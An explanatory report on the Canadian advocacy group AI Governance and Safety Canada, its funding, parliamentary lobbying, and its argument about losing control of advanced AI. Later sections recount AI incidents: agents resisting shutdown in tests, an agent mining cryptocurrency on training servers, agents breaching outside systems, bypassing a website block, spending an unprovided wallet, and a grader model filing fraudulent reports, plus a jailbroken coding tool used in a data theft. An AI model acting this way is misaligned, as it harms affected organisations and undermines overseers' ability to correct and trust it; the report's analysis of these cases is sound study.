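# AI Governance and Safety Canada: how it seeks to influence Ottawa and what it asks for

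## What AIGS Canada is and how it tries to persuade Ottawa

AI Governance and Safety Canada (AIGS) is a small nonpartisan not-for-profit in Ottawa. It tries to persuade federal politicians and officials that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, and that Canada can help prevent one. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, a former climate campaigner and Green Party candidate, founded it in 2022 and still runs it. He and the first members began by asking what people can do "in Canada, and from Canada" to make AI turn out well, a question that still appears near the top of the organization's *Who we are*. The words "from Canada" matter because American and Chinese companies build the most capable systems, so a law that binds only firms in Canada would leave most of the danger untouched. AIGS therefore asks for diplomacy, up to a global treaty, as well as measures at home.

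A few terms come up constantly in its work. In *Preparing for the AI Crisis*, the group's latest white paper (a short policy document for decision-makers), Tessari L'Allié (2025) defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as the first AI systems that can match or outcompete humans in the real world. Superintelligence, or ASI, is AI vastly more capable than humans, and he expects it to follow AGI shortly. An AI agent pursues a goal by taking actions on a computer with little supervision, whereas a chatbot only answers prompts. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against human wishes and people cannot correct it or shut it off, possibly ever. AIGS believes that AGI may be only a few years away and could bring loss of control.

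### People and money

In the summer of 2022, the community that became AIGS was a couple of local meetups and a few dozen people who had come across concerns about AGI. Tessari L'Allié and his co-founder Mario Gibney, who had started an AI safety meetup in Toronto, brought them together online, and the organisation incorporated on 4 April 2023. About 700 people have since signed up to volunteer. Most volunteers can spare a few hours a week, and many leave when they find a job. Tessari L'Allié is the only full-time employee, and he worked without pay for part of 2023.

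AIGS had revenue of about C$80,000 in 2025, double the year before, and has C$150,000 earned or pledged for 2026. It nearly shut down in 2025. On 1 September, its bank account was empty, it owed a supplier C$4,000, and its founder had reached the limit on all three of his credit cards. A last fundraising email brought in C$20,000 the next day.

AIGS is short of money partly because it chooses not to take any from abroad, although the big funders of AI safety work are American. A group that uses American money to press the Canadian government for policy risks being accused of foreign interference, and Tessari L'Allié thought the risk to AIGS's credibility was too great. Those funders are also charities, so they could not legally pay for the political work at the core of what AIGS does. AIGS missed out on several grants in mid-2025 for the same reason, because it could apply only for the apolitical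 part of its activities.

*Doom, Inc* (Brownell, 2023), a long article for the Canadian business newsroom The Logic, described that year's open letters on AI risk as part of a coordinated and well-funded effort to convince lawmakers and the public that AI threatens human existence. The two American organisations behind the letters had both received money from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker whose main funders are Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. One of the two, the Future of Life Institute, replied that it had received none since 2020. Brownell tied the funding to effective altruism, a movement that urges people to direct their careers and donations to wherever they do the most good. She also quoted Richard Sutton, a Canadian pioneer of AI research, who had read the main books on AI risk and found frightening scenarios in them but no argument.

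The article reports that Tessari L'Allié received two personal grants in 2022, of US$87,000 and US$17,000, from the Long-Term Future Fund, which has links to effective altruism and takes money from Open Philanthropy. He replied that the grants went to him as an individual, and that AIGS was funded by small and medium-sized donations and accepted no foreign funding. He said it was fair to question people's motives, but that the effective altruists he had met were mostly "well-meaning nerds".

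His answer is accurate but incomplete. The two grants together came to more than AIGS raised in all of 2025, and they supported the founder while he built the community that AIGS grew out of. AIGS's rule against foreign money protects its independence today but does not change how the group started. "Well-funded" is nonetheless a poor description of AIGS. About twenty people attended the rally on Parliament Hill where Brownell watched Tessari L'Allié speak in October 2023.

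The group published a reply, *AIGS's rebuttal to The Logic's article "Doom Inc."*, which conceded that it had come out of the article "relatively unscathed" and defended the wider movement on five counts:

- Brownell had attacked the funders of safety work without addressing the risks that worry them.
- Spending to make AI more capable was a hundred times greater than spending to make it safe.
- People would worry about AI even if effective altruism had never existed.
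- Hundreds of experts had signed a statement on extinction risk, and 28 countries, Canada among them, had recognised that AI could cause a catastrophe.
- Concern about safety does not make anyone a "doomer", since people who thought humanity doomed would not bother with policy.

The first complaint is the most important, and it is half right. Who funds an argument does not determine whether it is sound, and most of the article is about funding. But Brownell did summarise the case for worry, though briefly and with little sympathy, and printed Sutton's objection to it, which AIGS did not answer. The comparison of budgets also partly misses her point, because she was writing about money spent to change what the public and politicians believe, while the hundreds of billions that AIGS cites go mostly to building AI.

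### From white paper to committee room

AIGS's theory of change, its account of how its activities should bring about the result it wants, begins with a short white paper on what Canada in particular can do. AIGS sends the paper to members of Parliament (MPs) and asks for meetings. It expects that MPs who leave those meetings concerned will invite Tessari L'Allié to testify before a committee, and that the testimony and the publicity it attracts will help persuade the government to act.

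The last link matters most and is the least certain. In Canada the Prime Minister and cabinet decide what the government does, while parliamentary committees study and recommend. Gabriel Ste-Marie, an MP for the Bloc Québécois, which runs candidates only in Quebec, said at a March 2026 hearing that a committee looks into AI, releases a report "and things carry on" (House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, *Evidence*, official transcript, 2026).

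AIGS has not always taken this approach. After incorporating in April 2023, it first sought press attention and placed an opinion piece in the Toronto Star, while newspapers were still covering an open letter that called for a pause in AI development. It then offered expert advice, publishing its first white paper in October and later spending weeks on amendments to the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, the federal AI bill that lapsed in January 2025. By September 2024 its leaders had concluded that a government could too easily ignore good recommendations, so AIGS turned to the public. Polls pointed to a Conservative victory in an election due in the autumn of 2025, and AIGS doubted that either Justin Trudeau, then Prime Minister, or the Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre would act on arguments alone. It also thought that this might be the last federal election before someone built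 superintelligence.

The result was the Coalition for Responsible AI, which AIGS Canada's *News* dates to 30 January 2025. It was mainly a communications campaign, meant to gather supporters, attract donors and press coverage, and make AI an issue that candidates had to address. But Trudeau resigned and his successor, Mark Carney, called an early election, leaving AIGS three months to prepare instead of the ten it had expected. Donald Trump's return to the White House turned the election into a contest over who could best stand up to him. The communications firm that AIGS had hired won little coverage, especially in English, and the group's one employee had too much to do. AIGS admits that the Coalition failed to win public attention. AIGS Canada's *Our Work* lists it as on pause, though a volunteer has since taken on relaunching it.

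After the election, AIGS went back to direct persuasion because it thought Carney might be open to it. He had helped manage several global crises, and his book on values suggested to Tessari L'Allié that he cared more about arguments than public sentiment. A well-made plan that reached him through trusted advisers might therefore succeed where a publicity campaign could not. This is a guess about Carney's character, and it suited a group that had just failed at publicity and had no money to try again.

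The following months were nonetheless the most successful in AIGS's history. It published its new white paper on 21 October 2025, during the government's thirty-day public consultation on its next AI strategy. New donations paid for a part-time outreach coordinator, who got hundreds of emails and follow-ups to the right MPs. This led to dozens of meetings and then six invitations to testify, and a video of one appearance spread widely on social media. It is hard to tell how much of this success AIGS owed to its reading of Carney. The founder admits that the timing of the consultation was luck, and the coordinator's emails went to MPs, not to the Prime Minister's advisers.

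### An hour before the ethics committee

AIGS practises nonpartisanship by looking for allies in every party. Its rebuttal to The Logic used the word "cross-partisan", which is perhaps more exact. The method is easiest to see in the hearing of 26 January 2026 (House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics, *Evidence*, 2026). Bad roads had delayed the other scheduled witness, so Tessari L'Allié was the only witness for the first hour.

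He started with harms the MPs already knew about. Teenagers had killed themselves after conversations with chatbots, and developers could not reliably predict what their own models would do. He moved on to larger risks, telling the MPs that the world eventually recovers from a nuclear meltdown but may get no second chance with smarter-than-human AI. He then made the white paper's four requests, asking the government to treat AI as a crisis for the whole cabinet, lead global talks, build up Canada's resilience, and hold a national conversation about the future Canadians want.

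Michael Barrett, a Conservative, opened the questioning by asking what evidence justified urgent federal action and how Parliament could avoid making policy out of fear. Tessari L'Allié said that scams, cyberattacks and harm to teenagers need attention, but conceded that they do not in themselves justify a response from the whole government. He said they matter as early warnings of where the technology is going. Barrett then asked whether Parliament should deal with deepfakes by updating the criminal law or by putting duties on technology companies, and Tessari L'Allié favoured both. Barrett closed by suggesting that Parliament might first have to address these "very real and serious challenges". In the second hour he granted that superintelligence would be an existential crisis for the species, but he still wanted to begin with chatbots and sexual deepfakes. He disagrees with AIGS about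 what to do first, which matters greatly to a group that thinks it has very little time.

The other Conservatives also focused on present-day concerns. Michael Cooper asked about children who use AI companions and about a bill in the US Senate to ban such products for minors. Mr. Hardy raised layoffs, food banks, the water that data centres consume, and polarisation. Among the Liberals, Mr. Sari worried about Canada's dependence on foreign technology, and Ms. Church asked how labels on AI-generated material would look to an ordinary user. She also asked which "unacceptable capabilities" AIGS would prohibit, and Tessari L'Allié described systems that refuse shutdown or copy themselves. Mr. Saini asked whether regulation helps or hinders innovation. Ms. Lapointe asked what a middle-sized country can do internationally and whether Canada's current approach was a sound foundation.

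Only Mr. Thériault of the Bloc made loss of control his main subject. He asked whether defence was not a losing strategy if AI systems keep getting stronger, and why not negotiate a global ban if nobody understands how they work. Tessari L'Allié agreed that an international solution was the only lasting one, and that it could at least provide a pause.

He agreed with nearly everyone, which is how AIGS keeps its access to every party. He accepts the concern an MP brings, endorses a modest remedy, and then tries to connect it to what is coming. But an MP can take the modest remedy and leave the rest, much as Barrett did. AIGS is nonpartisan, but it does not keep its distance from those in power. In the white paper, Tessari L'Allié calls Carney arguably the best placed national leader in the world to organise a response to AGI, and he ended his testimony by quoting Carney in front of two opposition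 parties.

### Has the government followed its advice?

AIGS says on its website and in its 2025 white paper that the top recommendations of its 2023 and 2024 white papers, one from each, "were adopted". This is its main claim to have influenced a decision, and it can be checked against the two papers' lists of recommendations.

The first recommendation in AIGS Canada's *Governing AI* (2023) is a central AI agency, an expert team inside the Privy Council Office, the department that serves the Prime Minister and cabinet. The team would follow developments in AI, keep leaders informed, talk to the provinces and coordinate federal action. AIGS chose this location because it thought other departments, especially Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), lacked the incentives or the mandate to balance all the issues. In July 2024 the Prime Minister of Canada (2024) announced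 that Mark Schaan, a senior official at ISED, would become Deputy Secretary to the Cabinet for artificial intelligence in the Privy Council Office. In an interview for Global Government Forum's *Boosting productivity with AI* (2025), Schaan said the new secretariat was created at the end of that month. This closely matches AIGS's recommendation, which asked for action by the end of June.

The 2024 case is weaker. AIGS Canada's *Governing AI* (2024) first asks for a Ministry of AI with its own voice in cabinet. The ministry would house the bodies that regulate AI and be separate from ISED, because AIGS saw a conflict in one department both promoting and regulating the industry. AI gained a voice in cabinet on 13 May 2025, when Carney made Evan Solomon Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation, as GovInsider's *Canada appoints first AI minister* reported.

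The new post did not bring the separation from ISED that AIGS wanted. In June 2025 the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) assigned Schaan, still at the Privy Council Office, to support the new minister directly. By October he was back at ISED as associate deputy minister, where, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Mark Schaan*, he supports the country's "industrial AI and digital agenda". The minister thus relies on a senior ISED official. The move also somewhat diminishes the 2023 success, since Schaan had been appointed to lead AI work from the centre of government. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a think tank, pointed out that Solomon took office without a transparent mandate, after an election platform in which the Liberals had promised to "supercharge" the adoption of AI. The government appears to have created the post for a different purpose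 than the one AIGS had proposed.

Even if Ottawa had done everything AIGS asked, that would not show that AIGS was the cause. Tessari L'Allié says few other organisations were calling for these steps, and AIGS was early in calling for a central agency. But Cass-Beggs (2024), in *A Welcome Voice for Canada on the Future of AI*, also urged a central body for AI within government, three months before Schaan's appointment. The United Arab Emirates had appointed an AI minister years before Canada did. Credit for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a federal research body, is just as hard to assign. In *Initial Takeaways from the Canadian AI Safety Institute Launch*, da Mota and Cass-Beggs (2024) noted that it had many features recommended by experts, including their colleagues at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, an Ontario think tank. AIGS has published no account of which officials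 read its papers or what they did with them.

AIGS has had less success with the requests lower down its two lists. Both lists asked for more than C$500 million for research on safety and governance. The 2024 federal budget set aside C$2.4 billion for AI, of which C$50 million was for the safety institute. AIGS also asked the government to improve and pass the AI bill, but the bill died. It asked for nationwide public consultations, and the government held one, which lasted thirty days.

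Tessari L'Allié describes more modest progress than his organisation's website does. On 9 March 2026 Ste-Marie read back to him the requests he had made to the industry committee in January 2024, beginning with a central AI agency, and asked whether there had been any progress. He answered that there had been "some baby steps in the right direction", and gave the safety institute and the minister's talks with industry as examples. He did not mention the secretariat in the Privy Council Office, although Ste-Marie had just named the recommendation that AIGS counts as adopted. He had already told the ethics committee that the institute was a good step but a reaction to today's AI or yesterday's. The Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024) supports this to some extent, since its examples of misuse are disinformation, cybersecurity breaches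 and election interference.

There is much better evidence that AIGS has access in Ottawa than that it has influence. Federal departments have asked for its views on a voluntary code for AI companies and on the government's own use of AI. A former adviser to a senator has described coming across its work on the job and assuming that the group was bigger and richer than it is. MPs have clearly read its papers as well. At the March hearing, the Conservative Raquel Dancho took up with interest the proposal for a permanent task force on AGI under the Prime Minister. Ste-Marie also suggested to the industry committee that a special committee of the House follow AI as it develops. Both MPs sit in opposition. Getting MPs to raise such ideas is a considerable achievement for a group of this size, but cabinet has not taken them up, and Tessari L'Allié acknowledges that superintelligence is not yet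 a political priority in Ottawa.

Since then the government has moved somewhat in AIGS's direction. In September 2026 Solomon said he had talked with his foreign counterparts about an international organisation for AI safety (BNN Bloomberg, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026). In November Nichols reported that Canada had signed an international declaration on AI safety and security (*Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). AIGS had been asking for this kind of international leadership since 2023. But other governments, Anthropic and OpenAI signed the same declaration, so Ottawa hardly needed AIGS to persuade it.

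## The argument that humans could lose control of AI

Tessari L'Allié words his case a little differently each time he makes it, but it runs roughly as follows:

1. The leading AI companies are trying to build AI that is smarter than humans.
2. They may succeed within a few years.
3. They admit that they do not know how to control such a system.
4. If one came to treat people as an obstacle to its goal, there is no guarantee that anyone could ever bring it back under control.
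5. Governments should therefore prepare for the shortest plausible timeline, even if a longer one is more likely.

Hardly anyone disputes the first step, though the others are more open to question. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all named AGI as their goal, and even critics who think AGI gets far too much attention accept that the companies want it. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper for the European advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as confident that his company knows how to build AGI.

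### How soon

In the October 2025 white paper, Tessari L'Allié says nobody knows how many technical breakthroughs AGI still requires or whether AI will keep improving exponentially. The answers determine how long governments have to prepare. But he includes a table of dates, each with a question mark, and says the world may have less than 18 months to put global solutions in place, which would mean acting by April 2027.

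He has given parliamentary committees several other estimates. The earliest is in his January 2024 statement on the federal AI bill, which AIGS Canada published as *“Canada’s on us” L’Allié delivers moving oral testimony on Bill C-27*. The later ones are from his appearances before the ethics committee in January 2026 and the industry committee that March.

| Occasion | Estimate | Dates this implies |
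|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Human-level AI in as little as 2 to 5 years, according to many leading experts; a 5–10% chance in 2024, according to engineers at the labs | 2026 to 2029 |
| October 2025 | AGI "2027?", superintelligence "2029?" | 2027 and 2029 |
| January 2026 | 2 to 5 years, according to the heads of the labs; 1 to 3, according to other experts; 10 to 20 with luck | 2027 to 2031, or as late as 2046 |
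| March 2026 | AI that can do every economic task in "probably another six, 12, 18 months" | September 2026 to September 2027 |

The experts' range in January 2024 and the company heads' range in January 2026 were both two to five years, so the predicted dates moved two years later. Then, within six weeks, Tessari L'Allié's own estimate became much shorter. He told the industry committee that AI had gone from only talking to being able to act. He also said the answer depends on how AGI is defined. If it means a system that people could permanently lose control of, he said, "we're probably not there yet". He compared reaching AGI to driving into a city, where it is hard to say which suburb marks the arrival.

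By December 2026 the first of his March dates has passed, and no AI system can do every economic task, but the other dates remain open. We can learn little from the engineers' forecast for 2024, because an event with a 5–10% chance usually does not happen. Loi and colleagues cite a bolder forecast by Altman that AGI could arrive in 2025. The heads of AI companies have an interest in making their products sound imminent, and AIGS relies heavily on what they say. Still, 2027 is not an absurd guess. By the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents were capable and persistent enough to break into another company's systems without being asked.

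### Whether anyone could regain control

Tessari L'Allié calls himself a generalist, and for the third step he relies on people inside the labs. He told the ethics committee that they say they do not know how to control the systems they are building and that this scares them. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, gave MPs on the industry committee a more detailed account in March. In 2023 and 2024, he led the team at Anthropic that tested whether its AI could pursue hidden agendas. He said Anthropic had adopted a policy of never releasing a model that it could not prove safe, then found that it could not prove its models either safe or dangerous. Anthropic dropped that provision two weeks before the hearing. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has also expressed concern, calling for stronger safeguards and international coordination on the company's *Alignment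 Research Blog*.

But Duvenaud also said that safety mechanisms are where they need to be "for now", because current models cannot carry out a long, patient plan to take over. He thought models with that ability were probably six to 18 months away, but did not predict a takeover. The labs' admission concerns systems that do not exist yet, and the labs may learn to control them in time. Yann LeCun, then Meta's AI chief, argued in 2023 that people will find ways to make AI safe, as they have with every other technology (Snyder, 2023, *Is artificial intelligence a threat to humanity?*). AIGS answers that people made those other technologies safe by learning from accidents. In the white paper, Tessari L'Allié compares building AGI to building a spaceship with all of humanity aboard for the first test flight.

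That answer works only if the fourth step holds and a single failure could be final. The scenario does not require malice. Someone gives a poorly designed system a goal, and the system keeps pursuing it even when people tell it to stop. Anyone who tries to switch the system off is then an obstacle to that goal. If the system also plans better and acts faster than people, they may fail to stop it.

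In 2024 Tessari L'Allié argued that a system smarter than us is by definition one that can outcompete us, so if it turned against us "we will not be able to stop it" (AIGS Canada). A definition cannot establish that, because the outcome would also depend on which computers, money and machines the system could reach, and on what tools people had to defend themselves. In the later white paper he made the weaker claim that there is "no guarantee" of regaining control, which is much easier to defend.

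Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, thought superhuman intelligence was entirely possible. But he told The Logic in 2023 that the extinction scenarios would require people to give AI access to virtually all of society's most sensitive systems, which he found "virtually unthinkable". His objection is a good one, but it has weakened since. Companies now sell agents built to operate other people's software and accounts, and some agents have reached systems that nobody gave them access to. Agents are still very far from controlling everything a society depends on.

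Richard Sutton, who found no argument in the main books on AI risk, also told Brownell that people were "using all the levers to generate fear" and that the books' scenarios of runaway AI did not seem particularly plausible to him. The charge that there is no argument fails against AIGS, because its five steps form an argument, and someone who rejects the conclusion has to say which step is wrong. Sutton's doubt about plausibility is more serious. It applies to the fourth step, for which AIGS has mostly offered analogies and expert opinion.

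Nicole Janssen, who co-leads the Edmonton company AltaML, told Snyder that she had at first paid little attention to the 2023 statement on extinction risk "because I thought it was so outlandish". She wanted regulation and worried that talk of extinction would distract people from working on it. She also said the other side wanted to "end AI", although the statement asked only that the world make reducing the risk of extinction a priority. AIGS cites the statement in its own support. The signatures show that many people who understand the technology share the worry, but the statement does not explain how the catastrophe would happen.

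Tessari L'Allié responds to the charge of fearmongering by saying that fear should not paralyse anyone. When Michael Barrett raised the matter at the ethics committee, Tessari L'Allié said that AI has many good uses in fields such as health care and energy, and that people should be "clear-eyed" about it rather than enthusiastic or pessimistic.

### A precautionary argument

The last step is a claim about how to act under uncertainty. At the same hearing, Mr. Thériault of the Bloc Québécois asked why the white paper's timelines were so short. Tessari L'Allié answered that with luck there would be 10 to 20 years to prepare, but that a lab could unveil something close to superintelligence tomorrow, though it probably would not. He said a responsible government has to prepare for the near scenarios first and can take its time afterwards. Tessari L'Allié agreed when Thériault described this as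 taking precautionary measures.

AIGS does not say how likely loss of control is. The claim that there is "no guarantee" of regaining control would be true whether the chance of failure were 1% or 90%. A government can draw up emergency plans or monitor AI agents without knowing the odds, just as it prepares for earthquakes, because preparing early does little harm and could prevent a catastrophe. A more disruptive measure, such as the halt to the newest agents that AIGS requested in March, is harder to justify this way. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how large the danger is and how much the measure would reduce it.

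A made-up number would not help either, as Loi and colleagues argue in their position paper. They object to calculations that multiply a guessed probability of extinction by countless future generations, so that the result always outweighs any present harm. AIGS makes no such calculation and talks about Canadians alive today. They also object that people who warn about AGI treat it as inevitable, when whether to build it is a political choice. This objection does not fit AIGS well, because Tessari L'Allié asks in the white paper whether anyone should build AGI at all, and wants the public consulted before anyone does.

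Their objection about priorities is harder to answer. AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously, but it thinks the focus on AGI draws attention and money away from harms that are already happening, such as discrimination by algorithms and poor conditions for the workers who train AI. Tessari L'Allié wants governments to address present harms too, and he says many existing laws would help if regulators had the resources to apply them. But he also said that dealing with current harms while ignoring the larger picture is playing "whack-a-mole", and he wants the government to reassess its other priorities in light of AI. He seems to rank long-term risks above present harms, and AlgorithmWatch would reverse that order. In Ottawa, at least, AGI has not pushed present harms aside, since they took up most of the MPs' questions in January.

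### Behaviours that people can test for

"Loss of control" is too vague to legislate against or to measure. AIGS breaks it down into what it calls unacceptable capabilities, which it first proposed putting into the AI bill. In the version that Tessari L'Allié gave the industry committee, these belong to systems that, without their users' instruction or authorisation, can:

- detect and evade monitoring;
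- rewrite their own code;
- make copies of themselves;
- spawn other AI systems;
- commandeer resources;
- refuse shutdown.

In January he had also included deceiving the user. Each item describes something an observer could see. A tester can give an agent an ordinary task in a closed environment, try to turn the agent off partway through, and count how often it interferes. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter et al., 2026) reports tests of this kind on several models. Some interfered in up to 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to. Others behaved quite differently, and the results varied with how strong and clear the instruction was and where it appeared in the prompt. Such tests are more useful than arguing about whether machines will rebel, because people who disagree about superintelligence can look at the same count.

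The list has two weaknesses. It names capabilities, but tests like this one measure how systems tend to behave, and a model that never copies itself may still be able to. It also mixes ordinary behaviour with alarming behaviour. Tessari L'Allié told the same committee that agents often create other agents on their own initiative because a team does the job better. This counts as spawning other AI systems without instruction, and it was routine in March 2026. A legal ban would have to distinguish a helper agent that finishes its task and stops from one that nobody can account for.

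### The incidents

In January, Tessari L'Allié said these behaviours were starting to appear in tests. By 9 March he was telling MPs about incidents, three of which can be traced.

The first was the theft of data from the Mexican government. He said hackers had manipulated Anthropic's Claude Code and that the tool had planned and carried out most of the campaign itself. The account comes from Gambit Security, an Israeli startup, which found that an unknown user had got Claude to help break into several government bodies and steal 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records (Claims Journal, 2026). Claude at first warned the user about malicious intent and sometimes refused, but eventually ran thousands of commands on government networks. Anthropic banned the accounts. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*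 describes a small group of attackers and nine agencies, following a longer technical report that Gambit released in April.

This account calls for caution because Gambit published its findings as it announced US$61 million in funding, and Mexico's tax authority and electoral institute both dismissed the reported breach, according to SC Media. Gambit's strategy chief described plans that told a "human operator" what to attack next, so people were still directing the work. If the account is right, it shows that AI can make a few criminals far more dangerous, but it does not show an AI escaping anyone's control. Tessari L'Allié did not claim that it did, and presented it as an example of weaponised AI before turning to loss of control.

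His main example of that was an agent from the Chinese company Alibaba, which he said had devised an elaborate hack to mine cryptocurrency "for itself" while working on an unrelated goal. The original source is *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical paper on an AI model called ROME. Alibaba's cloud firewall had flagged suspicious traffic from the team's training servers. The team first suspected a misconfiguration or an outside intruder. But the traffic kept recurring, and they found that its timing matched episodes in the training records when the agent was using tools and running code. The agent had diverted computing power to mining and made unauthorised network connections, which neither its instructions nor its tasks called for.

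This is the best of the three examples because nobody set it up as a test, it happened on real infrastructure, and it fits "commandeer resources" exactly. But "for itself" goes too far. The paper describes the mining as a side effect of training an agent by trial and error, and gives no sign that the agent had any use for the money. A standard security tool also caught the mining.

The third case involved a robot dog. Tessari L'Allié told MPs that an AI system patrolling a room had learned that a button on the wall would stop it from finishing, and had rewritten its own code to ignore the button. Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* describes the original experiment, in which a language model steered the dog and sometimes acted to prevent the shutdown after seeing someone press the button. It did so in 3 of 10 trials with the real robot and in 52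 of 100 simulated ones. It changed the software that handled the shutdown, not the model itself. Explicitly telling it to allow shutdown made the behaviour rarer but did not eliminate it in simulation.

Researchers disagree about what such results mean. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined an earlier Palisade test of Gemini 2.5 Pro and concluded that the model was making a misguided attempt to complete what it took to be its main goal. The model stopped resisting once the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority. This is evidence against the idea that today's models want to survive, but AIGS's argument doesn't depend on that idea. Its fourth step describes a system that puts its task ahead of the people trying to stop it, which fits DeepMind's explanation. It is somewhat reassuring that clearer instructions were enough for that model in that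 test, but the high rates that Schlatter et al. found suggest that they will not always be enough.

Much stronger evidence arrived after the hearing. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had breached parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal evaluation. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's investigation found that training may have encouraged the behaviour, because models had sometimes been rewarded when they got results by unintended means. In September OpenAI acknowledged another, previously undisclosed episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reported that independent researchers had found about 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki.

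By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes several. One internal model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had initially blocked it. The model repeatedly questioned in its written reasoning whether this was ethical, but went ahead anyway. Another spent cryptocurrency from a wallet that the testers had not given it. In a third case, a model assigned to grade other models tried to submit fraudulent reports.

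None of these cases was a full loss of control. OpenAI says it has since extended its monitoring and cut models off from the live internet during training and evaluation. It also took one misbehaving internal model out of use while it built new safeguards. OpenAI reported that when it replayed a small set of the situations in which that model had misbehaved, the safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions and missed only minor ones. Tessari L'Allié called the cases he knew of in March "precursors" to agents that could permanently evade human control. The word fits these cases too, if the same behaviour persists in more capable systems.

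The delays are more troubling than any single incident, because a company cannot correct behaviour it has not noticed. Most of the 19 cases happened in May or June, and OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. Misbehaviour may also become harder to notice. Fortune (2026) reported that the written reasoning of OpenAI's newer model, Astra, reveals substantially less about potential misbehaviour than its predecessor's did. This evidence supports Tessari L'Allié's claim in March that the publicly known incidents were very likely "just the tip of the iceberg". The problem is not confined to OpenAI. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, includes 21 cases from Anthropic's own reports and leaves out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. METR cautions that public accounts often contain too little information to judge a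 case.

### Losing power without a rebellion

Duvenaud agreed with Tessari L'Allié in March that very capable models bring a serious risk of loss of control, but his opening statement to the industry committee described a different danger, in which no AI system disobeys anyone. In his account, AI becomes as good as people or better at almost all important white-collar and decision-making jobs over roughly five to ten years, and later at nearly everything else. Employers who keep using people lose to competitors who do not. Workers then permanently lose their bargaining power because nobody needs their labour.

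In the less familiar, political part of the argument, Duvenaud said that governments treat citizens well partly because they need them. Spending on schools and universities pays off because educated people make a country richer. Once machines do the work, the same money brings a better return in data centres, power plants and robotic factories, and citizens become "troublesome wards of the state" with little recourse if the state neglects them. This could happen even if everyone involved preferred to put people first, because any country or company that held back would fall behind.

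He anticipated the objection that people made similar predictions during the Industrial Revolution and were wrong. He said that new jobs would appear this time too, but that AI would eventually do those better as well. A harder question is whether people lose their political power when their work is no longer needed. Pensioners have a great deal of power, but they live in societies that still depend on other people's work, as every country has so far.

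In AIGS's white paper, Tessari L'Allié also expects mass unemployment and falling tax revenue, and predicts that people will increasingly defer to AI in personal and public decisions. But he treats job losses mainly as an economic shock that governments must prepare for, while Duvenaud thinks they could weaken the public's control over government. A reliable way to make AI obey would solve the central problem in AIGS's argument but not Duvenaud's, since obedient machines would replace workers just as thoroughly. Duvenaud sees two possible solutions. The world could agree not to build AGI, or it could redesign its institutions so that governments serve people they no longer need, which he said nobody knows how to do. He did think that legislation, at its usual pace, was better suited to this danger than to the one Tessari L'Allié had described.

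## Why AIGS wants Canada to lead talks on a global AI treaty

Duvenaud told MPs that nobody can solve these problems without global coordination, and AIGS's foreign policy rests on the same belief. In the white paper, Tessari L'Allié calls a global solution Canada's only option. His case for a treaty, which he took to two parliamentary committees in 2026, has four premises:

1. No state can protect itself alone from a smarter-than-human AI system, because one built anywhere could do harm everywhere.
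2. The United States and China are as exposed as anyone else.
3. They may therefore sign a treaty once a crisis strikes and they see no alternative.
4. Canada is well placed to have one drafted by then.

Canada could begin the plan even if neither superpower wants a treaty now. Tessari L'Allié told the ethics committee that the Trump administration was unlikely to lead international talks. He wanted Canada to start them anyway, propose texts and form alliances, so that politicians would have something ready to sign when they felt they had no choice. He said countries took decades to reach a global agreement on the environment, and he wanted them to start drafting an AI treaty before the crisis hit.

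The white paper gives several reasons for choosing Canada. The country has a good international reputation and top AI researchers who could work on solutions. Canada is unlikely to build AGI first, which should make it easier for others to trust as a neutral broker. Carney has held senior roles through the financial, COVID and climate crises and knows many foreign leaders. AIGS also thinks Canada is stable and educated enough to try out the public consultations it wants before anyone decides to build AGI.

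### What a deal could contain

The white paper mentions options ranging from a statement of shared principles to restrictions on AI development that countries enforce worldwide, but it does not propose a particular treaty. It also outlines four broad approaches that people in the field often discuss.

Governments could shape what the labs do by regulating those on their own territory or by buying shares and board seats in foreign ones. Since the leading labs are outside Canada, Canada would mostly have to do the latter.

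Countries could instead pool their resources in a central project, a "CERN for AGI" named after the European physics laboratory. It would hire enough talent and buy enough computing power to lead the field, and share the benefits evenly. To end the race, it would have to overtake companies that are already spending enormous sums.

Another approach is to give all nations the latest models at the same time and spread the profits, so that no lab, country or rogue AI system gains a decisive advantage. This does more to prevent concentrated power than to prevent loss of control. If a model is dangerous, giving it to every government creates more chances for something to go wrong.

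One proposal is for the first lab that builds AGI safely to put that system in charge of governing AGI. It might act as an "AI cop" that polices other AI systems, or people who break a global treaty. Everyone else would have to trust the lab, and the lab would need to already know how to control AGI, which AIGS says nobody does.

AIGS does not choose among these and says all of them need more research. It also leaves open whether the world should pause AGI development. The white paper says that countries that pause alone would be at the mercy of those that do not, and that economic sanctions would probably not stop the holdouts.

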